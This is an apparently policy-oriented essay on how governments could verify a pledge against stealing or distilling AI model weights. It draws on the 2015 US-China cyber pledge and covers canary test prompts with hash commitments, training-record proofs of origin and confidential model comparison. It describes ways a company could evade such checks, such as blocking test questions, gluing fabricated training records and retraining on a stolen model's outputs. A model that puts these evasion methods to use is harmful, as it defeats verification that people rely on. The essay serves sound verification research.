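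Some public evidence pointed the same way. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But the name a model gives itself is weak evidence of its origin, and "Claude" wouldn't point to Fable in particular. The Insider suggested that K3's weights, which Moonshot planned to publish on July 27, might clarify the model's origin, but Kratsios had alleged distillation, which comparing weights would normally miss.

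The July claim may have disclosed too much for too little benefit. Anthropic's records could show requests arriving by several routes, but not necessarily that Moonshot had built a single internal platform to manage them. The claim therefore gave Moonshot a reason to look for an informant or a break-in. There may have been neither, as officials may have inferred the platform from the pattern of requests. Either way, the claim gave sceptics nothing they could verify.

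In September, Anthropic reported more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July. That total is much stronger evidence of distillation than Kratsios's post, though it doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from Fable. If the administration already had such figures in July, it could have asked Anthropic to publish them with the accusation, with little risk to any spy.

### Test prompts that lose their value

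The evidence from A's tests of B's product raises a different problem. Suppose A's developer planted stories about an invented family in its model, and B's product gives the grandmother's name when asked. To persuade outsiders, A has to publish the questions. B's company can then block any question about the family, or retrain the model so that it no longer gives the answers, perhaps within hours, and anyone who repeats the test the next day will find nothing.

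Publication also spoils the test for later cases. Once newspapers print the grandmother's name, innocent developers may train on those articles, and then their models can give the name too.

A developer that tests a suspected company's model reveals some of its detection method even before it accuses anyone, because the company can read every question customers send to its service. The developer can hide test questions among thousands of ordinary ones, but the company may find them later in its records. If the company has published its weights, these problems mostly disappear, because outsiders can repeat the test on copies the company can't change.

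B could also reply that A invented the test after the fact. With access to both models, A could try a million questions, pick the few hundred on which the models happened to agree, and claim to have planted those answers years ago.

A can answer this with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The common function SHA-256 produces 64 of them. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. The developer would proceed as follows:

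1. Before B's product comes out, write a file containing the questions, the expected answers, the scoring rule and the score that counts as a match.
2. Add a long random number, so that nobody can discover the contents by hashing likely guesses.
3. Publish the hash where nobody can backdate it, for instance in a newspaper.
4. Keep the file secret until the accusation, then publish it.

Anyone can hash the published file and compare the result with the hash printed in the old newspaper. If they match, the developer must have finalized the test by the day the newspaper appeared.

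The developer can reveal some questions and keep the rest secret. It can hash each of 1,024 questions together with its answer and its own random number, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat until one hash remains. This takes ten rounds, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The developer publishes the final hash along with the scoring rule. To reveal one question later, it publishes that question with its answer and random number, and the ten other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.

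A shouldn't choose which questions to reveal, because it could pick only those that matched. A public lottery held after the test could choose them instead. Suppose the lottery picks 20 questions, an innocent model has a 5% chance of matching each answer, and B's product matches 12. If the chances are independent, an innocent model would match at least 12 about once in 50 billion tries. If fine-tuning had left B's copy with only 3 matches in 20, an innocent model would match at least that many about 8% of the time, so A would have to reveal many more questions.

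The hash answers only some of the objections that B might raise.

| B's objection | Does the hash answer it? |
|---|---|
| A wrote the test after seeing the product's answers | Yes, if A published the hash before it could query the product |
| A changed the expected answers | Yes |
| A prepared many tests and revealed only the one that matched | Only if A has to reveal the result of every test |
| The test would also flag innocent models | No; A has to try it on unrelated models |
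| A made up the product's answers | No; independent witnesses have to ask the questions |
| The company learned the answers through distillation | No; the developer's query records may help |
| B's government had nothing to do with it | No |

The third objection matters because an innocent model has a 63% chance of matching at least one of 100 independent tests that each have a 1% false-positive rate.

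A could address the fifth objection by giving the questions in confidence to laboratories in several countries. The laboratories would all query the product on the same day and publish their results before the company had much time to react. They would need to use ordinary customer accounts, since the company might give different answers to a laboratory it recognised.

The developer can also publish a hash of the weights when it finishes training. If a laboratory later finds that B's model and the developer's share an origin, it can confirm that the developer's file matches the old hash. This would show that the developer had those weights by the date of the hash, without making them public. It would not rule out that B's company had them earlier, and the company might produce an old hash of its own.

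## Testing the procedure on the 2015 US-China pledge

Security firms were already tracking Chinese break-ins when Obama and Xi made their pledge in September 2015, so the case offers a rare chance to compare a state's behaviour before and after a promise not to steal. Firms, officials and critics discussed much the same break-ins but disagreed about whether China was complying.

### What FireEye counted

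The main study, FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), came out nine months after the pledge. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It had found 262 compromises (successful remote entries into a victim's network) by these groups, dating back to early 2013. American organisations suffered 182 of them, and the remaining 80 affected 25 other countries.

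FireEye charted how many compromises were active each month. Segal, in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, reads the chart as showing a drop from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported a 90% drop in two years. FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and concluded that the pledge was only one point in a longer series of changes.

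The monthly figures add up to far more than 262, so FireEye apparently counted a compromise again in every month that the hackers stayed inside. That makes the fall harder to interpret, because shorter stays would lower the figures even if break-ins continued at the same rate. For example, if hackers break into five new networks a month and stay in each for six months, the chart shows about 30 active compromises. If victims start removing them after one month, it shows about five.

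The counts for the last few months on the chart may also be too low. The national security blog emptywheel pointed out that FireEye's numbers might rise as companies called it in about hacks that had started months or years earlier. This delay could explain some of the fall after the pledge, but not much of the fall between mid-2014 and mid-2015, because FireEye had about a year or more to hear of those cases.

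FireEye saw mainly its own customers' networks, and its chart counts break-ins of every kind. The pledge allowed break-ins to read a defence contractor's plans, but the chart counts them the same as break-ins to steal a drug formula for a Chinese company.

In *2015 U.S.–China Cyber Agreement*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Chua (2017) complained that nearly everybody cited FireEye's chart without analysing it. Reading the monthly values by eye, he estimated that active compromises fell from 35 to 15 (57%) between December 2014 and August 2015, and from 10 to 3 (70%) between September 2015 and May 2016. He argued that the pledge had accelerated the decline.

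The numbers are too small to support this. If FireEye had later discovered two more compromises active in May 2016, the second fall would have been 50%, slower than the first. Chua also noticed that the count varied much less from month to month after the pledge, but a count that averages five can't vary by twenty.

### Eleven blocked intrusions

The first public accusation came less than four weeks after the pledge. CrowdStrike, a competitor of FireEye, announced that its software had stopped Chinese government hackers from entering five American technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies (Menn, 2015, *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*). CrowdStrike's timeline showed 11 attempts, the first on the day after the pledge. Addady (2015), in *Cybersecurity firm says China is still hacking American companies, despite agreement*, wrote that this evidence showed China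 had already violated the agreement.

CrowdStrike's evidence didn't show that China had broken the pledge when we check each element separately. The hackers had taken nothing, because CrowdStrike had blocked every attempt. It linked them to the Chinese government partly through their servers and software, but its co-founder, Dmitri Alperovitch, told eWEEK that he had no specific information about the chain of command. CrowdStrike inferred the commercial purpose from the victims' industries.

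emptywheel's *CloudStrike’s Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn’t Have Proof of Ongoing Chinese Economic Cyberattacks* (2015) attacked this last inference. Spies have many security reasons to break into technology companies, and the United States had itself hacked the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Drug companies are a less obvious security target, but a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2009 had listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure. China could say that it saw them the same way.

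Menn reported that FireEye also thought it was too early to call the activity economic espionage. In *How “Hat-tribution” on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, Carr (2015) thought China might well be keeping its word. The Chinese Foreign Ministry repeated that it opposed all theft of commercial secrets, and the White House declined to discuss CrowdStrike's conclusions.

CrowdStrike stopped the hackers before they reached any files. This protected its customers, but it also prevented anyone from learning which files the hackers wanted or who would have received them.

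### What American officials said in 2016

In February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that it "remains to be seen" whether the pledge would moderate China's economic espionage (The Diplomat, 2016). In a written assessment quoted in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (Schneier, 2016), his agencies noted that security firms had found limited continuing activity from China but had not verified that the state was behind it or that anyone had used the stolen data for commercial gain.

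Two months later, Admiral Michael Rogers, the head of the NSA, told senators that China was still hacking American companies. He said the "jury is still out" on whether it passed the data to Chinese businesses, Space Daily reported. The NSA can presumably see much more than a security firm, but either it didn't know where the data went or Rogers couldn't say without exposing a source.

By the end of the year there was more agreement that hacking had declined. Segal wrote that John Carlin, the senior American prosecutor, had confirmed FireEye's finding of fewer but more focused attacks. Chua recounts that in December Obama described Chinese economic espionage as "reduced but not eliminated". Alperovitch, of the security company CrowdStrike, agreed, and had already called the change the biggest success in the field in 30 years. In 2017 another security company, Symantec, reported a marked decline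 in activity by groups probably associated with China. CrowdStrike and Symantec had their own customers and data, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another article citing FireEye's chart.

The two governments could more easily check the commitment to help each other investigate cybercrime, because each knew whether the other had answered its requests. Their officials met in December 2015 and June 2016, and by August China's Ministry of Public Security said the hotline was running, according to Segal. Good cooperation on cybercrime didn't rule out continued theft, though, since a ministry that arrests criminals may know little about what the country's spies are doing.

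### Why the break-ins declined

The decline began a year before the pledge, so the pledge can't have started it. The pledge could have prolonged the decline, or China could have started to comply during the negotiations. The most dramatic drop came in the summer before the pledge, according to the Reuters story carried by NDTV. FireEye suspected that China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. But Washington was also threatening sanctions, which PBS says led Chinese officials into the last-minute negotiations that produced the deal. The threat, the talks and the visit came so close together that monthly figures can't separate their effects.

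Earlier American pressure fits the timing better. The Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014, just before the decline began. Kevin Mandia, who founded Mandiant and had just become FireEye's chief executive, credited embarrassment over both the charges and Mandiant's 2013 report on the army's hackers. The report is the less likely cause, since FireEye dates the start of the decline to more than a year after it. Mandia also had an obvious interest in thinking the report had worked.

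Domestic changes may have mattered as much. Xi's campaign against corruption, which began in 2012, targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An officer who hacked for a private client during working hours would have had good reason to stop, regardless of US pressure. Xi's main reorganisation of the military's hackers came on the last day of 2015, after most of the decline, though preparations for it may have disrupted operations earlier.

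The hackers may merely have become harder to detect. Segal quotes Dave Aitel, a former NSA official, saying "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". But FireEye found no coordinated change in the groups' methods, and one group used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Alperovitch also told eWEEK in 2015 that the hackers' infrastructure hadn't changed. However, this evidence comes only from hackers the firms still caught, and a group that had switched to undetectable methods would have disappeared from the data. By late 2017, CrowdStrike was describing more selective Chinese operations in *An End to “Smash-and-Grab” and a Move to More Targeted Approaches*.

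Other groups turned to different countries. FireEye tracked one group that seemed to stop targeting American victims and broke into organisations in Taiwan, India and Japan, though it still used hijacked servers in the United States. Segal cites a report by Kaspersky, the Russian security company, that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016. The change of targets was consistent with the pledge if those hackers wanted military secrets, but arguably not if they wanted designs for Chinese companies, because the pledge's wording doesn't limit it to American victims.

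FireEye could have tested some of these explanations by publishing separate monthly figures for American and foreign victims. If the deal with Washington mattered most, break-ins should have fallen faster in the United States than in countries without such a deal. Anti-corruption measures should have reduced break-ins in both groups. FireEye gave the split only for the whole period, so outsiders couldn't make this comparison.

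American pressure and Xi's reforms probably started the decline, and the pledge may have helped sustain it, but there is little evidence that the pledge had an effect of its own.

### The charge that China had resumed

Rogers was more critical in later written testimony, given after the Justice Department had charged three hackers from Boyusec, a Chinese security company. He told senators that hackers "based in China" had sustained espionage that exploited American business secrets. The Washington Free Beacon's *China Violated Obama-Xi Agreement to Halt Cyber Theft* presented this as a violation. But the pledge binds the Chinese government, and the testimony quoted in the article gives only the hackers' location, without linking them to the government.

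In March 2018 the Trump administration did accuse the Chinese government, after its trade office investigated China under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States impose tariffs in response to unfair trade practices. The office reported that China had conducted and supported intrusions into American commercial networks for over a decade, according to Asia Times. A presidential memorandum in the Federal Register (2018) said the intrusions gave the Chinese government access to trade secrets and supported its scientific, military and economic goals.

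This was a serious charge, but it used a different test from the pledge. The decade of theft it described includes many years before China made the pledge, and the pledge doesn't forbid theft for military modernisation. Inside Cybersecurity reported that the State Department, asked about the findings, said it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence and did not comment on the specific allegations. Another part of the government was using the thefts to justify tariffs, but the State Department had not said publicly that China had broken the pledge.

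The trade office went further that November, saying that China "shows no sign of ceasing" its support for commercial hacking, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, and that the thefts had become more frequent since March. FreightWaves' *USTR* mentions one example, a security firm's finding that attacks on manufacturers had risen sharply. That rise alone doesn't show who was attacking or why. CrowdStrike had better evidence of a change, since it reported an uptick in Chinese targeting and ranked China as the most active state in its data for the first half of 2018.

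The same month, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said publicly that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two alleged members of the group APT10 with a campaign against more than 45 technology companies and against firms that manage other companies' networks. Prosecutors said the two had worked with a regional bureau of China's Ministry of State Security. American officials called the campaign a breach of the 2015 pledge, and China denied ever taking part in or supporting the theft of commercial secrets.

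The APT10 case was much stronger than CrowdStrike's in 2015 because prosecutors named the hackers and a state bureau and alleged that the hackers had actually taken data. But the charges were conspiracy to hack, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and identity theft, none of which requires proof that a Chinese company was meant to benefit.

Both administrations also had political reasons for their conclusions. Obama wanted his agreement to succeed, and Trump's officials wanted grounds for tariffs. Chinese hacking probably did increase between 2016 and 2018, but these motives may explain part of the change in the US government's conclusion.

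### Same facts, different verdicts

FireEye's report lists ten cases, one of them involving four companies, in which Chinese groups were active in corporate networks between the pledge and June 2016. FireEye did not report seeing business files leave the network after the pledge in any of these cases. The hackers mostly installed hidden ways back in or collected passwords. In two cases they had packed up files, apparently to send them out.

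One of those two groups was collecting data on navigational software at an American technology company. FireEye wrote that such data could serve military, security and economic purposes equally well, and that FireEye could not determine the purpose of such a theft without seeing how the thief used the data. An American official could call this attempted commercial theft, and a Chinese official could accept every technical detail and still call it military espionage.

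They could also disagree when the purpose was clear. In 2017, Porter of FireEye considered the agreement a success, with theft of American intellectual property close to zero. But he also reported growing collection of business intelligence, probably to help Chinese competitors in negotiations. The pledge covers "confidential business information" as well as trade secrets, so a strict reader could call this collection a breach. Porter seems to have cared more that FireEye no longer saw thefts of clearly civilian technology.

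As emptywheel noted, proof that a stolen drug formula had helped a Chinese company might take years to appear, and finding it could still require spies inside that company.

### What a falling count would mean for AI models

A decline like the one FireEye reported was good news for American industry because the harm from hacking was spread over many companies. If hackers steal from 90% fewer companies, and the remaining thefts are no worse than before, most of the harm is gone. A similar decline in thefts of AI models could prevent much less harm, because one theft may give the thief nearly everything it wanted.

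Suppose B's hackers make 60 attempts a year to steal a leading model, and each has a 5% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, B has a 95% chance of getting at least one model. If B cuts the attempts to six, the chance falls to 26%. But if those six are more careful and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance falls only to 88%, even though A would see 90% fewer attempts.

Successful thefts would be too rare to show a trend. If A normally discovers two a year, it will discover none in about one year in seven even if B hasn't changed its behaviour. Attempts are more common, so A would learn more about B's behaviour by counting them across all the leading developers. To interpret the count, A would need several years of figures from before the pledge, collected in the same way, and would need to know whether the developers' ability to spot intruders had changed.

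Even a perfect count of attempts wouldn't settle a dispute over their purpose, like the one between CrowdStrike and its critics. If a developer blocked eleven attempts to steal its weights, B could still say that the hackers were working for its army.

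## Writing a pledge that can be checked

Disputes over the 2015 promise were repeatedly about why the hackers wanted the files. A pledge not to steal AI models could avoid much of that argument by treating theft as a breach whatever the thief's purpose.

### Clearer terms and a duty to answer

The core of such a pledge might read:

> Neither government will copy, or knowingly help anyone else copy, the unpublished weights of an AI model from the other country without the developer's permission, by any method and for any purpose. Neither will keep, use or pass on weights it knows were copied in this way. Attempts count as breaches. "Government" includes the armed forces, the intelligence services and anyone they pay or direct.

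"By any method" covers an employee who carries the weights out on a drive. The second sentence covers a ministry that buys stolen weights from a hacking company. Because the pledge counts attempts as violations, a developer can block an intruder early without ruining the case against him, though A would still have to show that he was after the weights.

"For any purpose" is the hardest part for governments to accept, because it also rules out military spying on models. If the two governments won't give that up, they could allow theft for military study but forbid passing the weights to any company. B could then not justify giving the weights to a company by saying it had taken them for its army.

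The pledge needs a separate clause on distillation, perhaps a ban on state support for collecting a model's answers through false identities. Otherwise the two governments will keep arguing about whether distillation is theft.

The pledge should also require an accused government to investigate and answer, because better definitions don't produce evidence. When A presents evidence, B would have to preserve the relevant records and reply to specific questions within, say, 30 days. Failing to reply would itself be a breach, which A could easily prove.

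A would first have to present some evidence. Eichensehr argues that international law should require public attributions to include enough evidence for others to cross-check them, and wrote in 2020 that the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands were blocking such standards. To protect its sources, a government could present test results from B's product instead of intercepted communications.

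Suppose 90% of innocent governments would answer in time, but only 40% of guilty ones would. In the earlier worked example, A put the probability that the charge against B was true at 57%. Silence from B would raise it to about 89%, and an answer would lower it to about 37%. But a guilty government will soon learn to answer, and then A will learn nothing from a reply unless it can check what the reply says.

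This design needs no new technology, and the 2015 deal already had something similar for cybercrime requests. The difficulty is getting governments to act on it. According to CSIS's *Creating Accountability for Global Cyber Norms*, all UN members accepted a politically binding framework for behaviour in cyberspace in 2021, but experience since 2015 shows that agreement alone isn't enough.

### A neutral body to investigate

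A and B could leave the investigation to people who work for neither government. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND study that Microsoft sponsored, proposes a consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research organisations. Possible members include CrowdStrike, Kaspersky and Huawei. Governments could volunteer information but not join, because they often won't publish their evidence and might steer the consortium away from cases that could expose their own hacking.

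A victim would ask the consortium to take its case and would open its own records to the members under a confidentiality agreement. The members would analyse the evidence separately before trying to agree, and would publish any dissenting opinions. The parties could respond before publication. The report would state a confidence level but recommend no punishment.

If a model were stolen, the body would have competitors from several countries examine the same logs, which is much better than relying on one security firm's word. Davis and colleagues had break-ins in mind, but the body could also test the suspect product.

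They call the consortium's lack of access to government intelligence a "key weakness". The consortium could declare that a case needs such intelligence but couldn't supply it, so it might never trace the hypothetical theft beyond the rented server.

Another problem is that only the victim could start a case. A developer that hopes to do business in B might prefer to say nothing, even though A's government is the one that signed the pledge. A pledge could fix this by letting governments refer cases and requiring developers to preserve their logs.

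B might also reject the result. International teams investigated the sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan in 2010 and the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014. North Korea and Russia denied the findings, but Davis and colleagues think the published technical details still persuaded most others. Persuading others would help A find allies for sanctions, though it wouldn't settle the matter with B.

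The investigators' funding could strengthen B's objections. Davis and colleagues suggest funding from philanthropists or companies such as Microsoft and Intel. Microsoft now sells access to AI models, so B could complain that the victims' industry was paying the investigators.

They describe their proposal as preliminary. The Stimson Center's *Whodunit in Cyberspace* later reported calls for more cooperative attribution and common standards of evidence, which suggests that no widely accepted attribution body existed yet.

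### Proof of origin

A pledge could instead require B's company to show that it trained its model itself. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, explain how an inspector could check this. The company would keep its training data, code and settings, along with the intermediate versions of the weights that developers routinely save. The inspector would then work through these records:

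1. **Check the start.** The company has to calculate its random starting weights and the order of its data from a hash of the whole data set. Changing one bit of the data changes both, so the company can't simply start from stolen weights and call them random.
2. **Measure each step.** The inspector calculates how far the weights moved between one saved version and the next, and looks for sudden jumps.
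3. **Test the model's memory.** A model usually predicts text it has just trained on better than similar text it hasn't seen. If a saved version shows no such advantage on the text it had supposedly just read, somebody may have invented that version.
4. **Repeat parts of the training.** The inspector starts from one saved version, trains on the data listed for the next stretch, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved version.

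If *V* is the version at the start of the stretch, *W* the next one in the records and *Ŵ* the inspector's own result, the error is

‖*Ŵ* − *W*‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *V*‖ + ‖*W* − *V*‖),

where ‖ ‖ means distance. Small differences between computers keep the error from being exactly zero even when the records are honest. If the company had invented *W*, and it lay equally far from *V* in an unrelated direction, the error would be about 1.4.

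A thief could train a model honestly for a while, then attach the later records of a model built from the stolen weights. Choi and colleagues call this gluing. They simulated it with two training runs of GPT-2, a small language model, by switching from one run to the other after the ninth saved version. The weights changed abruptly at the switch, and the later versions showed no lasting memorization of the text in the earlier records. Inserting made-up versions at the switch hid the abrupt change, but those versions failed the memorization test.

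The tests that need little computing matter because repeating the training takes a lot of it. Suppose the records cover 1,000 stretches of training and the inspector repeats 20 of them, which takes about 2% of the original computing. If the company invented a tenth of the stretches, the inspector has an 88% chance of picking at least one invented stretch. If there is only one join, the chance of picking it at random is 2%, so the inspector has to use the other tests to decide where to look. Choi and colleagues report that their new tests use 1.3% of the original computing when sampling 1% of the data.

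Their main experiments used a model with 124 million parameters, and the largest model they tested had 1 billion. They don't claim the method is provably secure, and they list several gaps. The method doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because nobody knows the data in advance. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to teach models to reason. The inspector also needs suitable hardware and has to see the company's secrets. The tests can miss small amounts of undeclared data.

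A no-theft pledge has a larger loophole. B's company could privately use the stolen model to generate billions of words, then train a new model on them from random starting weights. The new model's training records would all be genuine. The inspector should therefore ask which model wrote any artificial text in the data, but the company could lie about that. The company could also present perfect records for the model it sells while its engineers use a stolen one internally.

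Choi and colleagues' method also can't help a company that trained its model before adopting these rules, so the pledge would have to require the records from the first day of training.

### What the 2025 verification reports add

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that hadn't yet gone through peer review, describe six ways to check large AI projects. Some would help establish a model's origin:

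- Devices on the cables between chips could record traffic, which inspectors would compare with the training that the company declared.
- Power meters and similar sensors could help show whether the company had accounted for all its computing.
- Staff interviews and protected whistleblowing could reveal where the weights came from.

The paper concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips for months, and a thief steals a model partly to avoid such a project. Computing records could still reveal a theft. If B's company sells a frontier model but its records show no training run large enough to produce it, the model may be stolen. The company may also have used an undeclared data centre or a new training method that needs less computing power.

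The measures involving people are the closest to ready, though whistleblowers may be scarce where a state punishes them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the devices and chip features until there is much more research. One unsolved problem is detecting data and code designed to fool partial retraining. Harack and colleagues judge that states can't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort.

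### When inspection helps the next thief

B would probably demand the same access to A's developers, and inspectors who can see a developer's weights, code and network are well placed to help steal them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this kind of problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side can exploit what it learns. Let *t* be how much an inspection reveals. An agreement that needs inspections is possible only if

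*t*(minimum to reassure) ≤ *t*(maximum that is safe).

When the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection will do, even if both states would prefer an agreement.

Their clearest example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The inspectors wanted to see some of Saddam Hussein's palaces, and the office that hid the weapons programmes also protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took Saddam's resistance as evidence that he still had weapons.

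Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worse when other secrets are kept near what inspectors need to see. With AI, the model that inspectors need to see is itself the secret. Unlike an inspector who looks at a missile, one who copies a weight file leaves with a working copy of what they inspected.

Even a small risk of theft at each inspection could make a pledge counterproductive. As an invented example, suppose B has a 40% chance of stealing A's best model in a given year, and a pledge with inspections would cut that to 20% if the inspections were harmless. If B's inspectors visit A's developer four times a year and each visit has an independent 5% chance of enabling a theft, the total chance rises to 35%. If the risk per visit exceeds about 7%, A would be safer without the pledge.

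Refusing an inspection is therefore weak evidence of guilt. The country with the better models also has more to lose from mutual access, so A may be more reluctant than B.

### Comparing two models in confidence

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that the inspector needs to learn only whether the models match. Their account of the INF Treaty supports this. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. They later proposed a sensor at one missile factory that would show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

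For AI models, A and B would agree on one of the tests that compare how two models arrange their units, and on the score that counts as a match. Each side would inspect the test program and the machine, then load its own model's weights in encrypted form. The machine would run the test, display "match" or "no match", and erase everything else.

If the machine works properly, a hundred yes-or-no answers reveal at most 100 bits of a model that contains trillions. The two sides should still limit the number of tests, because a cleverly chosen question could reveal something valuable about how B's company built its model.

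With such a machine, the risk from each comparison might fall from the invented 5% to 0.5%. Four comparisons a year would then leave B with about a 22% chance of stealing the model, close to the 20% chance it would have under the pledge if inspections carried no risk. But if the machine fails, the thief may get the whole model at once.

Scher and Thiergart point out that Nvidia's chips already have a feature that could run only code both sides have approved, while hiding the data from both. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. B might also distrust an American chip, whatever its security features. A neutral inspector would avoid some of these hardware problems, but Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides would have to trust the inspector's competence and impartiality.

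Cryptography could eventually reduce the need for trust. A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove a statement about secret data without revealing the data. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies such proofs to trained models, including statements that compare two versions of the weights. But whoever makes the proof has to know all the secret data, and neither A nor B knows both models' weights. The method is better suited to a company comparing two versions of its own model.

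B's company could also load a harmless model into the machine and keep selling the stolen one. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a service that attaches to each reply a proof that it came from the model the company had committed to. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation. The verifier works back from one output, picking one random unit in each layer and recalculating its value from the layer before. A few samples might expose a substantially different model. These methods could show that the model being compared is the one on sale, but they would not cover a copy that B's company never offers to anyone.

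A could also cheat by loading B's published weights and calling them its own. To prevent this, A should have to use weights whose hash it published before B's model came out.

### Choosing among the designs

| Design | What it would catch | Main cost | What it would miss | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear terms and a duty to answer | Silence, and thefts that the 2015 wording allows | A has to show some evidence, and may have to give up military spying on models | A convincing lie | Ready, if governments agree |
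| Neutral body | Thefts that leave good evidence with the victim | Funding, and access to the victim's records | Orders visible only to spies | Proposed |
| Proof of origin | Products built directly on stolen weights | Full records, and a few per cent of the original computing | Undeclared copies, and models trained on a stolen model's answers | Tried on small models |
| Confidential comparison | Two models with a common origin | A machine or inspector that both sides trust | Copies that B doesn't submit | Probably years away for rival states |

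The first design is the best place to start because A can use evidence from its own networks and B's public products, without opening a developer's systems to B. The governments could add a neutral body soon afterwards. Requiring companies to keep training records now would also be sensible, even if nobody can inspect them safely yet, because a company can't create genuine records later.

A and B could test confidential comparison on models that both companies have already replaced. A leak would do much less damage, and both sides would learn whether the machine works. But verification that covered only old models wouldn't be effective in Nitze's sense, because B would already have gained most of the benefit of a theft by the time it was detected.
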